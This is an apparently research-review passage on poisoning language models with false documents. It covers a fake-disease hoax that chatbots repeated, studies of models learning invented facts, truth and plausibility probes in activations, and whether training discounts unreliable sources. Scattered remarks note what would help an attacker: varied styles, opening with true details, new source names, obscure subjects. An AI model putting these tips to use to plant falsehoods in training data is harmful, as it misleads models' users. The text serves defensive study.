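In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, papers that have not been peer-reviewed. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, answers from Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and answers from Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

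The preprints were full of clues. Osmanovic Thunström listed some of them in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*:

- The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city don't exist.
- The methods section states that the entire paper is made up.
- The funding came from the Galactic Triad and the Sideshow Bob Foundation.
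- The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab.

When a user described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania once the user had ruled those out.

This was data poisoning only if the false text reached the models through training. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises that route and points to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. But she also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet, and she doesn't describe a test that would show which route the text took.

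Search is a more likely explanation than training for the earliest replies, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and a developer would have had to collect it, train a model on it and release that model within about six weeks. Later replies could have come from either search or training. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to show which, as would comparing models whose training data ended before and after March 2024.

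If the text arrived through search, the chatbots had at least part of it in their prompts and still repeated it. That doesn't show that they couldn't detect the hoax, because users had asked about a disease or their symptoms, not whether a paper was genuine, and a search may have returned only a blog post or a summary without the clues.

People also missed the clues. A peer-reviewed journal published a paper that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal did not retract it until March 2026. That paper may be more dangerous as training data than the preprints, because it repeated the claim without the jokes. A model that recognised the preprint as a hoax and learned nothing from it could still have learned about the disease from the paper.

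### Learning from fiction

Novels and stories also contain false statements, yet a chatbot can usually explain both that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street and that he never existed. Ordinary training could teach a model to separate fiction from fact in the same way as with the Monday satire, since reviews and encyclopaedias call Holmes a fictional detective. Those sources don't exist for a character who was invented last week and appears in a single document. Finetuning on false facts might also make a model worse at separating fiction from fact after it has learned to do so.

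To study how models learn facts that they can't have met before, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, built a dataset of invented events. GPT-4o did the writing, in four steps:

1. It wrote short premises for 100 events.
2. It expanded each premise into a fact sheet with people, places and other details.
3. It turned each fact sheet into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts.
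4. It wrote questions about the documents. The researchers tested models only on those that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the document.

Researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models became better at answering four-option questions about the events in the invented documents, even though they had not trained on the questions. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement. Larger models improved more, which is consistent with the concern that models that are better at detecting incoherence may also be easier to poison.

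The form of the text also affected how much the models learned. Training on the fact sheets improved their answers to the questions least, even though they had nearly memorised the sheets. They learned more from the more varied documents, so an attacker might do better to tell the same false story in several styles than to repeat a bare list of claims.

These gains overstate how many invented facts the models learned. In one version of the experiment, the researchers removed all documents on one-third of the events from the training data. Accuracy on questions about those events still rose almost as much as it did for the events in training. The models may have picked up GPT-4o's habits in inventing names and details, or the events may have overlapped more than the researchers intended. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they can't cleanly separate learning the facts from learning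 the style.

The results also do not show that the models took the events to be real. A reader who knows that Sherlock Holmes is fictional would still choose Baker Street from four possible addresses. Because the researchers avoided fantasy and science fiction and made the documents resemble ordinary web pages, the texts are closer to the hoax about the Viking anchor than to a novel. Researchers could test whether the marks of fiction limit what a model learns by presenting the same events to one model as news and to another as a short story, then asking both models open questions to which "that never happened" is a possible answer.

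## Plausibility and truth in a model's internal activations

A model's assessment of a bad document depends on how a user phrases the question, and nobody asks for an assessment during training. Activations give more direct evidence of what a model computes when it is only processing a text. Researchers have searched them for signs of how plausible an event is and whether a statement is true, since both properties matter for poisoning.

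### Probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, distinguish four categories of event:

- Probable, such as chilling a drink with ice.
- Improbable, such as chilling it with snow.
- Impossible, because it breaks a law of nature, such as chilling it with fire.
- Inconceivable, because it makes no sense in any world, such as chilling it with yesterday.

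For each pair of categories, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separates the two. They used matched sentences, such as ones about baking a cake in different places, including a freezer.

1. They ran the model on both sentences of a pair and saved its activations at the final full stop, at one layer.
2. They subtracted one list of numbers from the other.
3. They averaged the differences over all the pairs, which gave a direction *v*.
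4. To classify a new pair, they computed *h*·*v* for each sentence, where *h* is its list of activations, and compared the two results.

The directions also worked on three datasets that were not used to find them. One includes biological impossibilities, such as a baby about to be born with wings, although the impossible events used to find the directions all broke physical laws. Results were mixed for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

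A simpler method would be to ignore the activations and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tried this on 35 pretrained models that had no chat training. Their sentences differ in one word, as in these endings to "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

| Ending | Possible | Related to the rest of the sentence |
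|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes |
| guest | yes | no |
| medication | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no |

The models usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than "stamp" or "medication". But when the choice was between a possible ending like "guest" and an impossible one like "medication", every model preferred the impossible one at least half the time. The models seem to have relied partly on which words tend to appear together. Larger models did no better. In a family of ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, performance on this comparison never rose above chance during training, while performance on the easier comparisons improved.

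The test is narrow, with 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, and every impossible sentence puts a thing in a role that only a living being could fill, or the reverse. Lepori and colleagues class such sentences as inconceivable rather than impossible. On the same English material, their directions reliably picked out the possible sentence, while the probabilities were systematically misleading. The comparison gives the directions an advantage, because the researchers fitted them, but not the probabilities, to labelled examples.

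So a model's activations can contain a distinction that its output probabilities don't reflect. The loss depends only on those probabilities. A training program that gave less weight to high-loss sentences could therefore penalise the sentence about the guest more than the one about the medication, even if the activations distinguished them correctly.

Choosing between two sentences is also easier than judging one alone. For single sentences, Lepori and colleagues compared the activations with human judgements. They described each sentence by its position along three of the directions, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict what share of people would put it in each category. They tested each prediction on a sentence they had left out of the fitting. The examples below, which the researchers selected, show the predicted and actual share of people who called an event possible, using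 activations from Gemma-2-9B.

| Event | People | From the directions | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Staying awake for five hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Staying awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Across the full datasets, the directions also predicted people's answers better than sentence probability did. Three random directions did worse, so the advantage isn't just from using three numbers instead of one.

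The distinctions appear in a fixed order during training. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, the activations first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. The order was the same from shallow to deep layers and from small to large models. A model that encounters poisoned documents early in pretraining may therefore be able to recognise nonsense but not yet able to tell an improbable event from an impossible one.

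Some evidence suggests that models use these directions. When the researchers added the direction for impossible events to Gemma-2-2B's activations, the model suggested measuring furniture with a telescope and a microscope instead of a tape measure and a ruler. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and some of the altered outputs were garbled.

### Valid arguments and plausible conclusions

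A detector of bad documents should distinguish coherence from plausibility, which models don't always do. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested this with short arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. For example, "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, while "no dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" is invalid.

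They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world, so their result concerns truth as much as plausibility. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, judged validity with these accuracies:

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | true | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | false | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | true | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | false | 98.0% | 100% |

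When the model answered immediately, its accuracy on valid arguments was 39 percentage points lower if the conclusion was false, and its accuracy on invalid arguments was 31 points lower if the conclusion was true. Writing out its reasoning first removed most of the difference, and written reasoning also reduced the effect across the ten models tested.

One possible reason is that models represent validity and truth similarly. Bertolazzi and colleagues found one direction in the activations that separates arguments the model labels valid from those it labels invalid, and another that separates statements it labels true from those it labels false. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For validity and truth it averaged between 0.53 and 0.64, depending on the model and prompt. This similarity does not seem to arise just because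 both directions encode a positive answer, since the validity direction was much less similar to those for other yes-or-no judgements. Its similarity was only 0.10 to 0.13 with a direction for whether one term is a broader category than another, and slightly below zero with one for whether a request is harmless.

Adding the truth direction to a model's activations could change its verdict on validity, and adding the validity direction could change its verdict on truth. Models in which the two directions were more similar confused truth and validity more.

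This matters for documents because validity is a strict form of coherence. A model might overlook a gap in an argument for something true, or find fault with a valid argument from an odd premise. The risk is greatest when the model can't reason in writing first, as in ordinary training, where it only computes a prediction for each token.

### Do truth probes work on new topics and formats?

Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that a small classifier trained on a model's activations could predict whether a statement was true. Burns and colleagues found a similar signal without labels. Marks and Tegmark then argued that truth corresponds to a linear direction in the activations, which carries over between topics and sentence structures.

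Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) review this history in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, including Levinstein and Herrmann's early finding that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Poulis and colleagues show that, for linear probes, this failure depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

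In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on the negated sentences, so they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. In the middle layers they worked well on both affirmative and negated sentences. Perhaps the early layers mainly represent whether a city and a country belong together. That would give the right answer for "is in" and the wrong one for "is not in", much as related words distorted the probabilities in Michaelov and colleagues' test.

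Larger models also seem to handle negation better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes generalized to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Differences in difficulty were harder to overcome. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on the longer lists, little better than guessing. Training on the longer lists raised it to 0.82, so the activations did carry some information about the answer. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three.

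These models had at most 9 billion parameters, and stronger models may do more of the calculation internally. Still, a probe trained on simple facts could easily miss a falsehood that takes several steps to detect.

Adding a question to the prompt also changes the activations. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions, and in some layers the probe trained on bare statements did much worse when the question was added. A probe trained with a question in the prompt may well fail in the same way on bare training text.

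*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested whether models have a single truth direction. It found that probes trained on one task often failed on another and that the directions for different tasks had little in common, and concluded that models have several separate representations of truth. But its probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct, not whether a statement the model reads is true, and only the second is directly relevant to training documents.

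In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specialised directions coexist. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

They also object to comparing probes by ordinary cosine similarity. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them, so two probes can differ a great deal in dimensions that hardly affect their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by *Σ*, the covariance of the test data:

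similarity(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀ*Σb* / √(*a*ᵀ*Σa* · *b*ᵀ*Σb*)

Two probes can point in nearly opposite directions by ordinary cosine similarity and still give most statements nearly the same score. For example, the hypothetical probes *a* = (1, 10) and *b* = (1, −10) have a cosine similarity of −0.98. If the activations have variance 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, weighting each dimension by its variance changes the similarity to +0.98. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary one explained 56%. Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence of separate representations, though the probes' failures on new tasks still need explaining.

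Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and probes trained on real facts generally score such sentences above false ones about the same stories. These probes may measure whether a statement fits what a model has learned about its subject, rather than whether the event happened, which would make them less useful for detecting false documents. The test compares fictional statements only with one another, so it doesn't show whether fiction as a whole scores lower than fact.

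Framing can also disrupt a probe. Ying and colleagues placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and counted the true ones as lies because they broke the instruction. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for honesty should have one near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they weren't reliably detecting either. Training on all the datasets together fixed this, but only because the training data included examples with that framing.

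Two other papers found problems with less familiar text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained new probes on altered statements instead of reusing old probes, so any failure would come from the activations rather than the choice of direction. It concluded that the separation between true and false depends on superficial resemblance to familiar text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models on statements that were neither true nor false. Probes with two answers often confidently classified these statements as true or false, while probes with a third answer did much better.

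The Viking anchor hoax might cause the same problem. A model trained on no other text about the pond has no stored fact for the claim to match or contradict, so a confident score from a two-way probe would be weak evidence of whether the claim is true.

### Why predicting text might teach a model to represent truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that the loss indirectly rewards a model for distinguishing true from false. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognised the first claim as false could predict the second one better.

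They tested the idea on artificial data in which each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. A true example might be "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, as in "France, Peru, Churchill, Oslo". The first pair therefore shows whether to expect a correct attribute in the second.

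Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute, and there are very many attributes to choose from. If it ignores the first pair, its best strategy is to give the correct final attribute a probability of about *ρ* and spread the remaining 1 − *ρ* over all of them. If it uses the first pair, it can be certain of the correct attribute in true examples and treat all attributes as equally likely in false ones. This saves log₂(1/*ρ*) bits of loss on each true example and log₂(1/(1 − *ρ*)) on each false one. The average saving is

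*H*₂(*ρ*) = *ρ* log₂(1/*ρ*) + (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1/(1 − *ρ*))

| *ρ* | Saving, true example | Saving, false example | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.081 bits |

The incentive is largest when half the examples are false. When only one in a hundred is false, it is small but not zero.

With 512 attributes, a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 9 bits on the final token. If *ρ* is 0.99, memorising the facts reduces this to about 0.17 bits, a reduction over a hundred times as large as the further reduction from then using the first pair. A model also can't identify "France, Peru" as wrong until it has learned that "Paris" is right. We should therefore expect the model to memorise the facts before it learns to use the first pair.

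It did when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer model with these settings. Within 1,000 batches the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false examples. A linear probe could not separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches, when the separation appeared suddenly. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute in false examples. With *ρ* = 0.999 the separation took longer to appear. With *ρ* = 1 there were no false examples to learn from, and the separation never appeared in this model.

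The researchers trace the separation to normalisation, a standard step that rescales a list of activations to a fixed length. In a simplified version of the model, it works as follows:

1. When the model reaches the second subject, its activations combine contributions from the first subject and the first attribute.
2. The subject contributes a pattern for the attribute it should have, and the attribute contributes roughly the opposite of its own pattern. If the attribute is correct, these largely cancel. If it is wrong, both remain, and the list of activations is longer in the geometric sense.
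3. Normalisation then enlarges the shorter list relative to the longer one, along with whatever else it contains. That includes the part that favours the correct second attribute.

Suppose this part has size 1, and the whole list has length 2 after a true pair and 4 after a false one. Rescaling both lists to length 8 increases the part to 4 after the true pair but only to 2 after the false one, so the model's prediction is more confident after a true pair. This normalisation also lets a linear probe separate the two cases, because any part that was the same size in both is now larger in the true one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in the simplified model, no linear probe could separate the cases at the first attribute without normalisation.

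The truth signal should also change how much a false example damages what the model has memorised. Training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If *ρ* is 0.99 and the model ignores the first pair, it gives the correct second attribute a probability of 0.99, so a false example lowers that attribute's score sharply. If the model has inferred that the example is false, the probability is about 1/512, and the score hardly changes. Detection would therefore make the model somewhat harder to poison, at least in this toy setting.

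An attacker could get round this by starting with true statements. A good hoax deliberately mixes true and false attributes, which the toy data never does. If the Viking anchor article began with accurate details about the village, a model that had learned this pattern would expect the rest to be true too.

### Evidence from larger models and real text

Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two stages, which confirms that the mechanism isn't limited to four-token examples. But Ravfogel and colleagues had paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text provides the incentive.

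They then tested Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, with sentences about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the right answer in a third was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the difference between the average activations for true and false statements to the model's activations tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences.

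The hypothesis predicts this drop, but there is a simpler explanation. Two sentences with the wrong language look like a pattern to continue, and models are good at continuing patterns whether or not they represent them as false. Misleading context can also change answers without any such pattern. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, and its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the context was several other agents agreeing on the wrong name. The success of the added direction is better evidence that truth is involved, though the direction could also work partly by making the model less likely to continue the pattern.

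Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, another model trained on ordinary text, show a less distinct sequence than the toy model. The researchers gave it groups of statements that were either all true or all false, and trained a probe to tell which:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

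Memorisation rose fastest at first, but the probe improved alongside it, without a long delay or a sudden jump. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model's training introduces new facts throughout. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that normalisation creates it. The toy model shows one way a truth direction could arise, but it may well arise differently in large models.

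The hypothesis also requires false statements to cluster in real documents, and the evidence for this is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of texts in which each event mentioned has a label for whether it happened. They found that 2.09% of the events with a definite label were "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, both events would have that label in about 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice that.

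But the labels don't identify false statements. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who created them for *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. "Certainly false" therefore means that the article presents the event as not having happened. If an accurate article reported that a band never arrived and that the organisers did not refund the tickets, both the arrival and the refund would count as certainly false. A fabricated battle described as fact would count as certainly true. So the figures show that events presented as not having happened tend to appear together, which is unsurprising in articles about failed plans or disputed accusations.

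The choice of documents is also a problem. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which describes the underlying collection, reports that they come from Wikipedia. Volunteers edit Wikipedia for accuracy, so it is a poor place to learn how falsehoods cluster on the open web.

The hypothesis may still be right, since a conspiracy site probably contains more false claims per page than an encyclopaedia. Testing it would require checking claims against the world rather than against the article. Semnani and colleagues' search for contradictions in Wikipedia suggests that a first step could be to count how often two contradicted facts come from the same article.

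### From single statements to whole documents

Nearly all these probes read short, self-contained statements, often at the final full stop. A training document may contain dozens of claims, some of them quoted, denied or spread over several sentences. A probe that works on "The city of Paris is in France" may not work on "He had moved there the year before", whose truth depends on earlier sentences.

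Even with a good probe for sentences, it isn't obvious how to combine the sentence scores into a score for the document. If one sentence in 40 is false, averaging the scores dilutes its effect, as averaging the loss did in the senator example. Scoring a document by its worst sentence avoids this but produces more false alarms. If the probe wrongly flagged 5% of true sentences, independently of one another, it would flag about 87% of 40-sentence documents that are entirely true.

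Giving a probe the activations at every token, rather than only the last, doesn't necessarily help either. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, two-way probes did worse with every token, while one of the three-way probes did about equally well in both cases.

Pythia's probe comes closest to assessing a whole document, since it judges several statements together. But those statements are all true or all false, and a poisoned article may mix the two. The work on coherence in activations used longer passages, but it didn't judge them one at a time or test whether they were true.

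Slocum and colleagues have used truth probes to examine planted facts after training, and a developer could use them to screen documents before training. For either purpose, it would help to know how a probe responds to a false claim in an otherwise accurate article. Researchers could take real articles, change one fact in half of them, and run a model over the full text without asking it any questions. They could then check whether the probe's score drops at the changed sentence, and whether it still drops when the subject was absent from the model's training data.

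## Does training discount unreliable text by itself?

Although the loss doesn't depend on whether a text is true, training could discount unreliable text in two ways. Mistakes may be harder to predict than correct answers, so a model that sees both might favour the correct ones. A model might also learn which sources and styles tend to be reliable, and then learn more from new text that resembles the reliable ones.

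### One problem with two answers

To test whether prediction favours correct answers, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on contradictory mathematics. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice with its steps written out, once solved correctly and once wrongly. One problem is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which equals 2*x* + 15. Some models trained on random errors and others on a systematic false rule:

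- With random errors, one step contains an arbitrary mistake, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11. Other problems contain other mistakes.
- With a false rule, every problem of the same type contains the same mistake. For example, the rule might multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2*x* + 5) becomes 6*x* + 5 and the final answer 2*x* + 5.

Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that only reproduced their frequencies would divide its probability equally between them. Krestnikov compared the correct solution with every error that the program writing the problems could have made, which for random errors was about 12 per problem:

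share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + *P*(error 1) + *P*(error 2) + …)

The neutral value is 50%, however many errors are possible.

| Model size (parameters) | Share against random errors | Share against a false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model favoured correct solutions over random errors, and only modestly. Small models spread some of their probability over wrong solutions that they never saw, so their low figures don't mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the correct solution's share was 99.7% in the largest model but 64.1% in the smallest. The measure could therefore miss a weak preference for correct solutions in the small models. On a second set of problems, the preference appeared at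 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

No model favoured the correct solutions when the wrong ones followed the false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter texts more probability. When a problem's two solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Poisoned documents are more like the false rule than the random errors, because somebody who wants a model to believe in a Viking anchor will describe the same anchor in every document. Random errors are more like slips of memory, which differ between writers. Krestnikov also tested a systematic change to ordinary text, replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for instance, every "France" became "Japan". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, the models preferred the original version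 of a new paragraph only 45.9% to 48.7% of the time.

Frequency had a much larger effect. When solutions using the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. Random errors needed a larger majority to have the same effect. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36.1% in the largest model. So an attacker who wants to change a well-known fact has to compete with all the correct documents about it. A hoax about an obscure subject, such as a village pond, may not have any correct documents to compete with.

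### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference

Researchers often measure such preferences by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a problem has ten possible errors, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any single error, so the model gets a perfect score in pairwise comparisons, even though it gives right and wrong solutions the same total probability.

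In Krestnikov's experiment, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution to the error in its training data in 87.4% of pairs, 37.4 points above chance. But the correct solution's share against all possible errors was only 9 points above neutral. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 71.7% of pairs, but the share against all possible errors showed no preference.

Letting a model write its own solutions doesn't entirely avoid the problem. The largest model solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. But when a model splits probability among many wrong answers, the correct answer can become the most likely one without gaining any probability.

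### Does compression explain it?

Krestnikov first suspected that compression explained the preference. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to record. One correct rule covers every problem of a type, but a model has to store random errors one by one. If this explanation is right, correct answers should have a larger advantage when the false system takes more information to describe. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways, and neither test supported it.

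In one test, the wrong solutions followed several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. Increasing the number of false rules from one to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, which an earlier version of the work presented as its main evidence. But the share against all possible errors barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. With ten rules, pairwise accuracy was 90.1%, but the share against all possible errors was only 38.7%.

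The other test used a single false rule of adjustable complexity. The wrong answer to *a* × *b* was

*ab* + *T*[|*a*| mod *L*]

where *T* is a fixed list of *L* numbers. With *L* = 1 the rule always adds the same number, and with *L* = 64 the model has to memorise 64 of them. Going from 1 to 64 in the largest model raised the correct answer's share against the single error in the training data from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all the errors on the list fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned the list spreads its probability over the numbers in it, so each one looks weak on its own.

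The first figure is also an exception to the earlier result. A rule that always adds the same number is systematic, yet the correct answer had a share of 55.6%, and 62.6% in the smallest model. This rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps correct. Krestnikov offers no further explanation, so it is unclear which systematic errors a model will discount.

Whether a model can predict the error seems to matter more than how complicated it is. In a further test, Krestnikov compared the correct answer with the same set of about 17 possible errors each time and changed only how the training data picked one of them. These are the results for a model with 474 million parameters:

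| What determines the error | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem (too hard for the model to learn) | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between errors chosen at random and errors determined by one digit. A share below 50% for the correct answer might mean that the model had come to favour the errors, or only that it was less sure of the correct answer. When compared only with the error that the digit determined, the correct answer still had a share of about 65%. Either way, the correct answer lost its advantage once the model could learn a pattern in the errors. A false claim repeated in the same form is even easier to predict, which makes it less likely that prediction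 alone will protect a model.

### Learning which source to trust

A consistent falsehood might still have less effect if the model has learned to distrust its source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this with artificial sources that the model could not already know. The experiments used the open model Pythia-2.8B and facts about 4,000 famous people.

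1. They replaced each person's name with a random alias in questions and answers such as "What did xyz do? Queen".
2. They wrote definitions that say whom an alias stands for, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag, a random string that acts as the name of a source.
3. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with another never did. For instance, one might define an alias as Socrates when all the answers described somebody else.
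4. They finetuned the model on these definitions and questions together.
5. They finetuned it again on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This time there were no questions, so the model had no evidence about which definitions were right.
6. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model's answers matched the new definitions more often when those definitions carried the reliable tag. Both tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from the first round of training. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned from ordinary training how much to learn from each source. They describe the effect as small but statistically significant.

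The discount was also only partial. In the first round, the unreliable definitions made the model's answers slightly worse than they were with no definitions. The model had therefore internalised some of them, even though this made the training questions harder to predict.

The training losses for the two tags were almost identical, so the model learned to reproduce both kinds of definition about equally well. The difference appeared only when it had to use the definitions. A filter that removed documents with a high loss would therefore have treated the two sources alike, and testing whether a model can repeat a planted sentence could miss this kind of resistance.

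Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When half of each tag's definitions were right, the model treated the two tags the same. When 95% of the good tag's definitions were right and 95% of the bad tag's were wrong, the model internalised the good tag's wrong definitions more than the bad tag's right ones. It followed the source's reputation even when the questions and answers contradicted that reputation. This could help an attacker who takes over a respected site's address, as in NIST's example.

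The researchers also tested a third tag, which the model had never seen before. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under the new tag than with those under the reliable one. They don't know why, and the order reversed when they trained on all the data in one round. If the first result carries over to real sources, an attacker could get around a bad reputation by publishing under a new name.

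### What the effect depends on

Larger Pythia models showed more implicit meta-learning, which first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may have more to do with larger models knowing more about the people in the definitions than with learning to judge sources. For instance, a model can notice that a definition placing Socrates in Britain is wrong only if it knows he didn't live there. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, but the results for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, were unclear.

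The effect weakened as the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) grew, and it almost vanished when each update used the whole dataset. But models trained that way also did worse on all the questions, so batch size may not have specifically affected how they treated sources.

One possible explanation is that training in small batches tends to favour weights for which different examples produce similar updates. After the first round, learning a reliable definition might therefore push the model more strongly towards the right answers about that alias than learning an unreliable one would. Before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the researchers calculated the updates that each definition and its questions would cause. The two updates pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, which is some evidence for this explanation.

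Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve only the useful kind. A linear probe offered little support for this, because it could not identify from the activations on a question which tag had accompanied the alias's definition. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as inference, in which the model treats the reliability of a source as a hypothesis that explains the rest of its training data. The paper doesn't settle how the weights produce that behaviour, though, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation.

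The effect also depended on the format of the definitions. In the tests that asked for the name behind an alias, it appeared only when the definition ended with the person's name. But it did not require knowledge from pretraining. A small model trained from scratch on a puzzle about lists of numbers showed a weak version of it, and an image classifier did much better with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one if its training data included enough aliases.

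### Formal style and majority opinion

Developers usually pretrain models on text with no tag or other record of where it came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that a model therefore has to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examined which styles have more influence when documents conflict.

The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each one two incompatible sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. The first set appeared in five texts written in one style, and the second in five texts written in another. After finetuning Llama-2-7B on all the texts, they checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability.

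| Styles compared | Share of facts on which the first style won |
|---|---|
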